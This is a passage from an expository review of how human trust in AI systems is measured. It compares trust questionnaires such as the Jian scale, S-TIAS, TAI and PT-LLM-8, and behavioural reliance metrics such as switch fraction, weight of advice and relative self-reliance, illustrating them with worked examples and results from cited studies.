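The researchers also asked participants whether they would use the system. The trust score, together with age, gender, education, general tendencies to trust, and which version the person had read, explained between 70% and 88% of the variance in these intentions. Without the trust score, the other variables explained between 32% and 64%. This is weaker evidence of predictive validity than the percentages suggest, because the questions on trust and intentions are similar. One of the three questions on intentions asks for agreement that "I would follow the system's recommendation", and the trust scale includes "I can trust the system". People answered both within minutes of each other, about the same imaginary product, and anyone who gives one a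 low rating will probably give the other a low rating to be consistent. The result shows that the trust score is associated with what people say they would do, and the researchers call for studies of actual behaviour.

People with a general tendency to trust machines gave higher trust scores, most clearly when the AI in the story had behaved well. A general tendency to trust other people was mostly unrelated to the scores. This is some evidence of discriminant validity, meaning that the scale does not just measure how trusting someone is of other people.

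### The three-statement short form

Twelve statements take too long to answer if a researcher wants to ask about trust several times during a conversation. The Australian researchers therefore looked for the statements that correlated most strongly with the rest of the scale and with intentions. They chose statements 6, 10 and 11, on confidence, reliability and trust, and called the result the Short Trust in Automation Scale (S-TIAS).

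In two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, half of the participants answered the full scale and half the short one. The good phone-plan assistant scored higher than the bad one on both versions. When the stories varied the assistant's performance, the difference was 2.1 standard deviations on the short form and 1.6 on the full scale. When they varied its integrity, the difference was 1.9 on the short form and 1.8 on the full scale. The short form distinguished honest from dishonest assistants about as well as the full scale, although none of its statements mentions honesty. Nobody answered both forms, so the studies cannot show whether the two would rank people in the same order.

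The short form had an alpha of 0.97, which is high because its three statements have nearly the same meaning. In Scharowski and colleagues' data, the statements all have loadings of about 0.95 on the trust factor, which implies correlations of about 0.91 between them and therefore an alpha of 0.97. The short form is quick and consistent, and a good choice for tracking trust during a task. But it contains no statement of distrust, so the experienced user in the example would average 5 on it, and their suspicion of invented references would not affect the score.

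### Why the two teams disagree about the total

Scharowski and colleagues strongly advise against adding the scores for the 12 statements together, while the Australian researchers conclude that the full scale is fit for measuring trust and continue to report one total. Both teams found two factors in their data. The Australian researchers' two-factor model, with a CFI of 0.96 and an RMSEA of 0.09, fitted about as well as the one for the videos. In 2008, Randall Spain and two colleagues had found the same two groups of statements in ratings of automated systems.

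The Australian researchers keep the total score because its alpha is high, which they take as a sign that all 12 statements measure something similar. This is weak support, because a questionnaire that mixes unrelated constructs can still have a high alpha. They also calculated alpha across people who had read about good systems and people who had read about bad ones, which spreads the scores out and makes alpha higher than it would be for one chatbot. A more direct test is to fit a one-factor model and check how well it fits. Scharowski and colleagues did that, but *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* includes no such model.

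The Australian researchers also caution that a single broad kind of trust might underlie both factors. No fit index can settle this, because a model with one broad factor above two narrower ones predicts the same correlations as a model in which the two factors correlate. They add that the split may come from the wording, since the statements that express distrust are also the ones that researchers reverse-score.

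The wording objection is serious because the two factors of the System Usability Scale turned out to come from the mix of positive and negative wording. Scharowski and colleagues reply that no theory justified splitting usability in two, whereas scholars have argued for decades that trust and distrust are distinct. That is a fair reason to expect two constructs, but it does not show that these 12 statements measure them separately, since careless reading of negative statements would produce the same two groups of statements.

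Their other evidence is that positive feelings during the video had a correlation of 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, while negative feelings had correlations of −0.32 with trust and 0.46 with distrust. If distrust were just the opposite of trust, the two correlations in each pair should be equal in size and opposite in sign, and they are not. But a habit of choosing high numbers on every questionnaire would produce the same pattern. For example, if the real correlations of positive feelings were 0.29 with trust and −0.29 with distrust, and the habit added about 0.12 to each, the results would be 0.41 and −0.17. Adding 0.07 to real correlations of −0.39 and 0.39 would give the results for negative feelings.

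Researchers could test the objection by adding statements that express low trust in negative words, such as "the AI is unreliable" or "I have no confidence in the AI". If answers to these group with "dependable" and "confident", the two factors reflect a difference in attitude. If they group with "deceptive" and "underhanded", wording is the more likely cause. A chatbot that is excellent at one task and poor at another would also be a better test than the videos, in which the chatbot was either always right or always wrong. Separate scores for trust and distrust are useful when people feel both, and the videos gave viewers no reason to.

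Publishing the trust and distrust scores separately takes no extra work and lets readers calculate the total for comparison with older studies. A team that only wants to know whether people prefer an old or a new version of a chatbot will usually reach the same answer with the separate scores or the total, since trust and distrust moved in opposite directions by similar amounts in the videos.

### The Trust Scale for the AI Context

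Robert Hoffman and three colleagues proposed an alternative in 2023, the Trust Scale for the AI Context (TAI). They took its eight statements from existing questionnaires, including the one by Jian and colleagues. Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 5. Seven are favourable, for example that the AI's outputs are very predictable. The eighth is "I am wary of the AI", and researchers reverse its score before averaging. Hoffman and colleagues gave no evidence of the scale's validity.

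The 1,485 people who watched the videos also filled in this questionnaire. The published paper gives the results only in its supplementary materials, but an earlier version, *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024), reports them in full. A one-factor model fit the data adequately (CFI = 0.986, SRMR = 0.021, RMSEA = 0.073), and alpha was 0.95. Whether the AI behaved well accounted for 50% of the variance in the score, slightly more than it did for the trust statements of the Jian scale.

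The earlier version also reports the fit for each video separately, which is closer to what a study of one chatbot would find. For the Jian scale, the researchers used two factors and left out statements 4 and 12, which ask about wariness and familiarity.

| Video | Jian scale, ten statements: RMSEA | Jian scale, ten statements: CFI | Trust Scale for the AI Context: RMSEA | Trust Scale for the AI Context: CFI |
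|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good chatbot | 0.110 | 0.943 | 0.089 | 0.959 |
| Bad chatbot | 0.064 | 0.982 | 0.047 | 0.992 |
| Good vehicle | 0.120 | 0.934 | 0.059 | 0.986 |
| Bad vehicle | 0.109 | 0.940 | 0.050 | 0.990 |

The newer questionnaire fitted the data better than the Jian scale every time. The Jian scale fitted well only for the chatbot that got basic facts wrong, a kind developers seldom evaluate. Leaving out the two statements improved the Jian scale's fit little. With all the videos combined, the CFI rose from 0.952 to 0.961, but the RMSEA worsened slightly, from 0.103 to 0.110. In the 2025 paper, the researchers kept all 12 statements.

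The newer questionnaire's better fit is less impressive than it looks, because it has only one unfavourable statement, and a single statement cannot form a group of its own. Its score also correlated at 0.93 with the trust score from the Jian scale, close to the limit of about 0.95 that random error allows, so the two measure practically the same thing. Researchers who want to measure only trust can use the newer questionnaire and avoid the dispute over the total, but it does not measure distrust separately.

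### Reworded and home-made questions

Researchers often change the Jian scale before using it. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications on trust in AI modify the questionnaires they borrow, for example by turning "the system is dependable" into "the artificial intelligence is dependable". Such small changes can matter because people judge the same technology differently depending on whether it is called an algorithm, a computer program or AI. Even the two validations tested different wordings, with Scharowski and colleagues asking about "the AI" and the Australian short form about "the AI assistant".

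The noun used for a chatbot in a questionnaire can also change what people are rating. Someone who agrees that "ChatGPT has integrity" may be thinking of the company that runs it, while someone rating "the chatbot's answers" probably is not. A few statements fit badly whatever the noun. For example, the statement about the system's actions causing injury makes sense for a vehicle but is hard to apply to a chatbot. It is good practice to recheck Cronbach's alpha and the factor structure after rewording, but few researchers do, and a study of 30 people is too small for factor analysis anyway. Scharowski and colleagues suggested in 2024 that teams with small samples should share their data so that others can pool it.

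Other teams assemble a questionnaire from several sources. The one in *Understanding dimensions of trust in AI through quantitative cognition* includes a statement that AI technology cares about our well-being, which hardly overlaps with anything in the Jian scale, so high trust could mean quite different attitudes on the two questionnaires. *Measuring trust*, a review of trust questionnaires for automation, people and online shopping, compares 46 of them, with 626 statements in all. The *Supplementary Materials for "How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?"* contain 11 questionnaires, all used in research on people and AI. One of these is for rating celebrities in advertisements, and respondents choose between "classy" and "not classy".

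According to a 2021 review that the Australian researchers cite, the most common practice is to write new questions for a single study, and many of these measures have only one question. A single question is not necessarily noisy, since ratings of "I can trust the AI assistant" in the Australian data correlated at 0.84 to 0.91 with the total of the other 11 statements. The main problem with home-made questions is that nobody can compare the answers with those from another study, or tell whether "How much do you trust this chatbot?" and "Was this answer trustworthy?" measure the same attitude. Scharowski and colleagues generally advise against single questions, but used one to measure perceived risk because no suitable questionnaire existed. One question was enough because they only needed to check that the vehicle seemed riskier than the chatbot.

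### Watching, reading and using

In both validations, participants judged an AI they had not used. The vignettes also describe what happened and how the experience felt. The positive phone-plan vignette ends with the participant "happy with it", so a high trust score partly reflects the reaction it describes.

People who use a chatbot have to judge its quality for themselves. The bad chatbot in the video made mistakes that any adult could spot, but real chatbots often make mistakes on questions that users ask because they do not know the answer. The validations show that trust scores fall when people can see that a system is untrustworthy. They do not show whether scores also fall when an equally untrustworthy system makes errors that are hard to spot, so it is unclear whether trust follows actual or only perceived trustworthiness.

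The participants also had nothing to lose, since viewers were not about to step onto the crossing and readers had not signed the phone contract. People may answer "I can trust the AI assistant" more cautiously when their next click commits their own money. Trust also develops over time, as users encounter a first mistake, see whether the chatbot corrects it and decide whether to keep using it. A 30-second clip or a paragraph cannot include that history, and the 12 statements could group together differently after people have had months of mixed experience.

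A more realistic validation would have people use one of two working chatbots for tasks with real consequences. For example, one chatbot could be right 95% of the time and the other 85%. The study would also need many more people. About six per group are enough to detect a difference of two standard deviations, like those in the videos, but detecting a difference in trust of 0.3 standard deviations between the working chatbots would take about 175 per group.

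## Questionnaires on perceived trustworthiness

Patients taking labetalol for high blood pressure typically start on 100 mg twice a day. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) showed some people a chatbot that recommended starting on 500 mg. The answer was fluent, gave a range of doses for later treatment and ended with a reminder to consult a health professional. Its actual trustworthiness was low because the dose was five times too high, but its perceived trustworthiness could still be high, since someone who doesn't know the usual dose can't see the mistake.

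Actual trustworthiness, perceived trustworthiness and trust can each change while the other two stay the same. If the developer of a chatbot corrects a wrong dose in its answer and leaves the wording alone, the chatbot becomes more trustworthy on this question, but a patient who never knew the right dose won't notice. If she then reads that the chatbot did well in a test on medicines, she may think it more accurate but trust it no more than before, because she still refuses to let any program decide what she takes. Trust can also fall on its own. Someone who asked about labetalol out of curiosity may have been willing to rely on the answer, but become unwilling when a doctor prescribes her the drug. Neither the chatbot nor her opinion of it has changed, but a mistake could now harm her.

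In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) measured how closely people's judgements of medical answers follow the answers' accuracy. They took patients' questions and doctors' replies from the website HealthTap and had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, answer the same questions. Four physicians judged the accuracy of the AI's answers. Then 96 people imagined themselves as the patient and rated a mixture of replies without knowing who had written them.

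| Reply | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Called it valid | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 4.26 | 95% | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 4.06 | 87% | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 3.85 | 81% | 3.68 |

The gap in trustworthiness between the accurate and inaccurate AI answers is only about a fifth of a standard deviation. The comparison with doctors is less alarming than it looks because the low-accuracy answers did not score significantly higher than the doctors' replies, some of which were hurried and full of typing errors, and people found the AI's answers easier to understand. "Low accuracy" is also a loose category that includes answers three physicians marked "maybe" and the fourth marked "yes", so some of these answers may have been incomplete rather than wrong. Language models have improved greatly since GPT-3, which makes errors rarer but not easier for a patient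 to spot.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Many questionnaires on trustworthiness draw on a model of trust at work that the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman published in 1995. They argued that people judge someone's trustworthiness by three qualities. Ability is skill in the area concerned. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that this person accepts. An honest, well-meaning friend has integrity and benevolence but may lack the ability to advise on medication. The three qualities are reasons for trust, and trust itself is the willingness to be vulnerable to the other person's actions.

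In 2004 the engineers John Lee and Katrina See described three things people need to know about a machine to judge whether to trust it: its performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works and whether that method suits the situation) and its purpose (why its designers built it). These correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence in people. For example, a pharmacy's chatbot might perform well on common drugs, work by producing likely words instead of looking up doses, and exist mainly to sell the pharmacy's own products.

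*Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* introduced the Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory for people judging scientists and other experts online. Its 14 items cover expertise (six), integrity (four) and benevolence (four). Some of the wording changes meaning when the source is a chatbot. A scientist is "highly trained" after years of study, but someone might call a language model "highly trained" only because developers call the process that produces it training.

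*Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) used the inventory to measure how participants rated a human technician who worked with an AI assistant. In the medical part of the study, alpha was 0.96 for expertise, 0.87 for integrity and 0.89 for benevolence, with 16 items instead of the original 14. The researchers analysed the three scores separately and used other questions to measure trust in the technician, in the assistant and in the two as a team, which is a good way to keep trust apart from perceived trustworthiness. Because participants rated a person, the alphas are not evidence that the inventory works for chatbots.

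### Whether a program can mean well

*I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies ideas from employee vetting to AI, argues that integrity, competence and consistency carry over from people to AI systems reasonably well, but that "benign intentions" are less clear-cut. This is a milder position than the view that ratings of a program's motives are meaningless because it has none. A patient who agrees that a chatbot cares about her may be rating the company behind it, its friendly style or nothing in particular, and the researcher can't tell which.

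The other answer is that the questions make sense if they ask about qualities a program can have. A chatbot can have integrity in the limited sense that it doesn't mislead people, admits when it has no source and applies the same rules to everyone. Lee and See's idea of purpose can stand in for benevolence, since a company can build a chatbot to help patients or to sell them something. These qualities also seem to matter to people. The University of Basel's *Conversing with chatbots* describes an experiment with an imaginary chatbot called Conversea, in which competence and integrity were important for trust, much as they are between people.

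Even so, separate questions about competence, benevolence and integrity may not yield separate judgements. In *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025), human participants' ratings of other people on these three traits were highly correlated. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which someone who seems competent also seems kinder and more honest. The effect is at least as likely with a chatbot, since the user has less information to judge it by.

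Integrity is worth measuring in a chatbot if the items describe behaviour, such as "it tells me when it is unsure". For benevolence, it would be clearer to ask about the company behind the chatbot, for example whether the company puts users' health ahead of sales. Patients can have a sensible opinion about that, and researchers know what the answer refers to.

### The PT-LLM-8

*Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness* (Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues, 2025) introduces the PT-LLM-8, a questionnaire specifically for language models. The team started from TrustLLM, a framework that divides actual trustworthiness into eight dimensions and whose developers tested 16 language models on more than 30 datasets. They turned each dimension into a statement for users, except that they replaced machine ethics with compliance with laws because they could not word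 machine ethics in a way that users could judge reliably.

Respondents think of the language model they use most and rate each statement from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely), which gives a total from 0 to 80. The team recruited 966 people in the United Kingdom and kept 752, with an average age of 29. They excluded people who failed attention checks and people who neither used their model often nor relied on it much, so the results describe fairly committed users.

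Alpha was 0.90. The researchers explored the factor structure in half of the sample and tested it in the other half. One factor was enough in both, with a CFI of 0.96 and an RMSEA of 0.09 in the test, after they let three pairs of statements correlate for reasons outside the factor. They also simulated 2,000 data sets in which their model was exactly true, and 95% of the RMSEA values lay between about 0.05 and 0.08. This suggests a slight misfit, although the researchers concluded that 0.09 could easily arise by chance. One general judgement therefore explains most of the answers, but not quite all.

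People gave higher scores if their model helped them in private life or at work and if they felt competent at using it. These three factors and frequency of use together explained 24% of the variance in scores, though frequency did not contribute significantly. Self-confidence and personality explained about 10%. The paper reports a clear positive effect of self-confidence in its results but no effect in its discussion.

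The study did not compare the PT-LLM-8 with a trust questionnaire such as the Jian scale, so it can't show that the PT-LLM-8 measures anything different from trust. The wording of the form makes a difference doubtful. Yankouskaya and colleagues distinguish carefully between trust and perceived trustworthiness, but the form opens by asking how far respondents trust their model, and every statement begins "I trust my primary LLM will". An item such as "My chatbot gives accurate information" would measure perceived trustworthiness more directly. Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026) gave the eight statements to 386 people in Spain and reported an alpha of 0.88 in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*. They refer to the result both as perceived trustworthiness and as a "trust score". People with higher scores tended to depend more on their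 model, both for getting tasks done and for company.

*The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* (2026) starts from the same distinction but measures the other side, a person's trust in a particular piece of AI health advice. The scale's developers say earlier questionnaires did not measure this.

### What a user is in a position to judge

TrustLLM's developers could test privacy and robustness with thousands of prompts. A user has only their own conversations and whatever they have heard elsewhere.

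| Statement (sense) | Mean (0 to 10) | Standard deviation | What a user can go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works well across topics | 7.95 | 1.72 | the topics they have tried |
| Complies with laws | 7.65 | 2.02 | very little without legal knowledge |
| Avoids harmful content | 7.50 | 2.16 | their own requests, if they recognise harm |
| Explains how it produces its answers | 7.30 | 2.10 | the explanation, but not whether it is true |
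| Uses feedback to fix errors | 7.22 | 2.20 | corrections within a conversation, not later changes to the model |
| Accurate | 7.07 | 1.84 | questions whose answers they know or check |
| Fair and unbiased | 6.78 | 2.35 | their own answers, but not what other people get |
| Keeps data secure | 5.93 | 2.68 | nothing in the conversation |

The patient with the wrong labetalol dose would probably rate the answer highly for accuracy and safety, although it fails on both. Users can judge explanations and breadth more easily, but still only in part. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and emails doesn't know how well it handles drug doses, yet breadth received the highest average rating.

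The privacy statement has the lowest average rating and the widest spread, as one would expect if people had to guess. Yet the privacy ratings correlated at 0.66 with the accuracy ratings, the second-highest of the 28 correlations between statements, even though how well a chatbot answers questions has no bearing on how safely the company stores data. A general liking for the chatbot would explain the correlation, and so might the two statements being next to each other on the list.

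Yankouskaya and colleagues recommend reporting the total together with the separate answers, and caution that the answers overlap heavily. Answers about privacy, laws and fairness are best read as opinions about the company's reputation. These opinions can matter a great deal, for instance to a hospital whose patients won't type in their symptoms. But improving the company's data security would not change them unless patients heard about it.

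### Cues that change the ratings

Users seldom see a chatbot's qualities directly, so they infer them from cues such as a cited source or a confident tone. In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) explain that for these inferences to be accurate, the system has to offer cues that are relevant to its actual trustworthiness, and the user has to notice them and interpret them correctly. Fluent prose, for example, is easy to notice but is a poor cue to whether a recommended drug dose is correct. In *On Trusting Chatbots*, Magnus (2025) surveys the strategies people use to decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots pose a new challenge.

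Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues found that attitudes to a virtual doctor ranged from no trust to complete trust, depending partly on people's personal benchmarks, their theories of how such a system works, and whether outside organisations had been involved in developing and testing it. Outside testing is a better cue to trustworthiness than tone, because an inaccurate system should be less likely to pass.

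In June 2025, Warren and colleagues tested several cues in one study with 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of labetalol. The researchers randomly varied whether the answer was right and which cue came with it: none, source icons, a confidence label or percentage, or source icons with confident or doubtful wording. People rated how accurate the answer seemed, from 1 to 5.

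Among people who saw a confidence cue, ratings averaged 3.77 for right answers and 3.62 for wrong ones. Ratings also averaged 3.77 for answers with a high-confidence cue and 3.62 for answers with a low-confidence cue, so the cue affected ratings as much as correctness did. The cue had about the same effect on right and wrong answers, so a wrong answer with a high-confidence cue would score roughly the same as a right one with a low-confidence cue. Both effects are small, at about 0.17 standard deviations. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen person who saw a right answer would have given a higher rating than one who saw a wrong answer only about 55% of the time.

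The researchers then told people whether the answer was right and asked again how much they trusted the chatbot. The gap in trust between right and wrong answers grew from 0.08 to 1.9 standard deviations, and the type of cue no longer had an effect. Trust fell further, on average, among people who had seen a high-confidence cue than among those who had seen a low-confidence one, so a company that overstates its chatbot's confidence may lose more of its users' trust when they find out.

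The source icons had no clear effect. Ratings of accuracy did not differ significantly between any two kinds of cue, or between any of them and no cue. Because participants saw screenshots and could not click the icons, this does not settle whether citations raise perceived trustworthiness in ordinary use. Warren and colleagues cite earlier research in which sources made an AI's answers seem more credible. The small difference between confidence cues and no cue is unsurprising, since that comparison combines high and low confidence, which have opposite effects on ratings.

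Tone can affect trust in the same way as a label. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) isolates the effect of tone by changing only the markers of certainty in an AI's explanations, for example from "might" and "possibly" to "definitely" and "without doubt". It does this in both correct and flawed explanations. The paper cites several earlier studies in which a confident tone increased trust even in wrong answers.

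How a chatbot handles a mistake also affects how trustworthy it seems. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a social chatbot called Drew gave people false information. Drew, an expert agent called Kerry or a web page then corrected the information. People rated Drew as more trustworthy and more expert when it corrected itself, and the source of the correction explained 7.5% of the variance in trustworthiness. Their ratings may be justified, because a chatbot that catches its own errors is more useful than one that leaves them for others to find, provided that it does so regularly and not just once in a script.

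Human-like warmth can also influence people. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that people agreed with a warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with a neutral one's. Agreement is a behaviour, and ratings need not change with it. Conversely, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed what people thought of a flattering chatbot without weakening its effect on them.

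### What a high score allows a researcher to say

If a hospital's patients filled in the PT-LLM-8 after using its chatbot and their totals averaged 65 out of 80, they would score about 0.6 standard deviations above the British users' average of about 57. The standard deviation of the British users' totals, about 13, is calculated from the published alpha and the spread of the eight ratings. The comparison is rough because the British users were rating a model they had chosen themselves and used often.

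The hospital can conclude that these patients think highly of the chatbot, and if it surveys similar patients after an update, it can tell whether opinion has improved. The survey doesn't show that the chatbot is accurate or that patients would rely on it for their own treatment. To establish accuracy, a pharmacist would have to check a sample of its answers.

To claim that patients can tell good answers from bad, the hospital would need to show that they give lower scores to a version with planted dose errors. Warren and colleagues' results suggest that the difference would be small unless the patients knew something about medicines. If the difference is small, an average of 65 could come from a dangerous chatbot as easily as from a good one. The hospital should be most worried if the pharmacist finds many errors and the patients' scores stay high.

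## Measuring reliance from behaviour

Researchers have to observe people's behaviour to find out whether they act on a chatbot's advice. Most use an experiment from psychology in which a "judge" makes a decision, hears from an "advisor" and decides again. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* traces the design to research on human advice, done well before AI was used as the advisor.

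Researchers can measure reliance by having a participant answer a question alone, often with a confidence rating, and then answer it again after seeing the AI's advice. Knowing the right answer, they compare the first answer, the advice and the final answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) adapted this design to conversation. Students answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than a scale model of the Earth the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each, before answering those five again. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for, whether or not it was true.

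Researchers need to record a person's answer before showing the AI's advice to tell whether the person followed the advice or already agreed with it. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 did this. However, making people commit to an answer first is also a known way to reduce over-reliance, called cognitive forcing. This standard design may therefore find less over-reliance than exists among people who ask a chatbot before thinking about the question.

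### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two common measures:

$$\text{agreement fraction} = \frac{\text{final answers that match the advice}}{\text{all final answers}}$$

$$\text{switch fraction} = \frac{\text{answers changed to match the advice}}{\text{first answers that differed from the advice}}$$

Raees and Papangelis describe the switch fraction as a share of all decisions, which gives a lower figure, so readers need to check which denominator a study used.

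When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far the person moved towards the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

If a user guesses that a bridge is 200 metres long, a chatbot says 300, and the user settles on 280, the user has moved 80 of the 100 metres towards the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.8. A value of 0 means the user ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it, and 0.5 means they settled halfway between their first guess and the advice. The measure can produce extreme values when the first guess is close to the advice. A user who guesses 299, hears 300 and settles on 310 gets a weight of 11. If the first guess is 300, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

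A weight of 0.8 brought the user close to the truth if the bridge is 300 metres long, but it turned a correct answer into an 80-metre error if the bridge is 200 metres long. The agreement and switch fractions have the same weakness. Suppose Nadia and Tom each answer 30 two-option questions. On 12 of them, their first answer matches the AI's and they keep it (10 of these answers are right and 2 are wrong). On another 10, their first answer is wrong and the AI's is right, and on the last 8, their first answer is right and the AI's is wrong.

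| | Nadia | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice (of 10) | 7 | 3 |
| Switches to wrong advice (of 8) | 4 | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 11/18 = 0.61 | 11/18 = 0.61 |
| Agreement fraction | 23/30 = 0.77 | 23/30 = 0.77 |
| Right answers at the end (of 30) | 21 | 13 |

Nadia and Tom each had 18 right answers before they saw any advice. Nadia then gained three and Tom lost five, yet the two measures are identical for both. Final accuracy, which 16 of the 22 studies in the review reported, does distinguish them. But it also depends on what people knew beforehand, so someone who knew all 30 answers and never looked at the advice would score highest.

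### Two rates for appropriate reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed measuring reliance with two rates, both taken from questions where the person and the AI disagreed and one of them was right. Relative AI reliance is how often a person who was wrong switches to right advice. Relative self-reliance is how often a person who was right resists wrong advice. For Nadia,

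$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{7}{10} = 0.7, \qquad \text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{4}{8} = 0.5$$

| User | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Right answers at the end (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 0.7 | 0.5 | 21 |
| Tom | 0.3 | 0 | 13 |
| Accepts everything | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Ignores everything | 0 | 1 | 18 |

A user who accepts every answer from the AI gets a perfect score on one rate and zero on the other, so either rate alone would be misleading. That user also finishes only one right answer behind Nadia, because this AI is right more often than the user is.

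The two rates also show whether someone can tell good advice from bad. Nadia switched to 70% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice, so she could tell them apart to some extent. Anyone who ignores the quality of the advice, whether by accepting it all or by tossing a coin, will on average have rates that add up to 1. Nadia's add up to 1.2 and Tom's to 0.3. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) instead divides the two switching rates, which gives Nadia 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. But a user who took 14% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice would also get 1.4, despite making almost no use of the AI, so it is better to publish both rates.

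A change to a system can raise one rate while lowering the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The examples seem to have made people more willing to accept both correct and incorrect advice, which would have looked like a success if only relative AI reliance had been measured. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) lists more than a dozen studies in which explanations failed to produce appropriate reliance.

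The experiments by Jones and colleagues give both rates for conversations. On the last question, the advisor always disagreed with the participant and was right about half the time. The rates below come from the share of participants whose final answer matched the advisor's.

| Advisor and question | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, a question the person was unsure of | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.94 |
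| GPT-5, a question the person was sure of | 0.78 | 0.37 | 1.15 |
| Another participant, a question the person was sure of | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.32 |

When people were unsure, they followed false arguments at least as often as true ones. They were harder to mislead when they were sure, though nearly two thirds of those who had been right still abandoned their answer when GPT-5 argued against it. The human advisors were less persuasive. Their listeners also seem to have been better at separating true arguments from false ones, but this second difference could be due to chance.

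Both rates are noisy for an individual, so researchers normally average over many people. Nadia's relative self-reliance is based on eight questions, so its standard error is about 0.18. What a person knows also affects which questions count towards each rate. An expert is rarely wrong where the AI is right, so their relative AI reliance can depend on just one or two questions.

Nadia would get 28 answers right if she scored perfectly on both rates, but that may be an unreasonable target because nothing on the screen may show whether she or the AI is right when they disagree. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people with the best result anyone could reach by combining the information in the person's own prediction and the AI's. This standard separates mistakes in using the advice from the bad luck that may keep her below 28.

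Researchers have not settled on the names either. Raees and Papangelis found three sets of terms for reliance. When a person starts with a wrong answer and switches to correct advice, one set calls this "appropriate reliance", another "correct AI reliance" and the third "beneficial over-reliance". The oldest of the three also counts any wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had already chosen that answer alone. By that count, Nadia over-relied on 6 of the 10 questions where the AI was wrong. By Schemmer and colleagues' method, she gave in to wrong advice on 4 of 8 questions. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) likewise sorts decisions by whether the AI was right and whether the participant's verdict matched the AI's. This method does not require a first answer, but it cannot separate people the AI persuaded from people who already agreed with it.

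### Calibration

To measure calibration, the match between a user's confidence in the AI and the AI's accuracy, a researcher can ask the user after each answer how likely it is to be right, then check. Suppose a user rates 100 answers:

| User's confidence in the answer | Answers | Share that were right | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 80% | 10 too high |
| 50% | 50 | 60% | 10 too low |

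The user's average confidence is 70%, and 70 of the 100 answers were right, so confidence matches accuracy exactly on average. But within each group of answers, the user's confidence is off by 10 points. The usual summary, the expected calibration error, averages the sizes of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group, and is 10 points here.

Good calibration does not guarantee good decisions. If an agent is right 70% of the time, a user who is 70% confident in every answer has a calibration error of zero but no idea which answers are wrong. If that user would be right only 60% of the time alone, they might sensibly accept every answer, and so have a relative self-reliance of 0.

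Many studies have no confidence rating for each answer and instead test whether trust or reliance rises and falls with the quality of the system. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, argues that researchers must vary that quality on purpose. An explanation that raises trust in a poor model is harmful, and researchers cannot detect this harm by studying a single model of unknown quality.

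Jones and colleagues had the assistant argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. Some students found out the right answer after each conversation and others did not. The table shows how many then took the assistant's side on the fifth question.

| | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who learned the right answers | 95% | 80% | 61% |
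| Students who did not | 90% | 88% | 89% |

The two rows come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 students, but a later experiment that randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not found the same pattern. Students adjusted their reliance to the assistant's record only if someone told them what it was. Chatbot users rarely get feedback that quickly.

These students were only 21% confident in their first answers to the last question, so many would have changed their minds without any advice. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have done so by chance, so the bad assistant accounts for about 20 points of the 61%. That effect is still in the wrong direction, because on a question with two options, the best response to an assistant that is always wrong is to choose the option it doesn't recommend.

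### How closely trust ratings follow reliance

In Warren, Shklovski and colleagues' *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people each judged eight claims with the help of a language model that had labelled each claim true or false. They could use the model's verdict or choose to do more research. They used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Afterwards they filled in a trust questionnaire, and their scores correlated moderately (0.425) with how often they had used the verdicts. Trust accounts for 18% of the variance in use, and if both follow a bell curve, the more trusting of two random people would also be the heavier user about 64% of the time.

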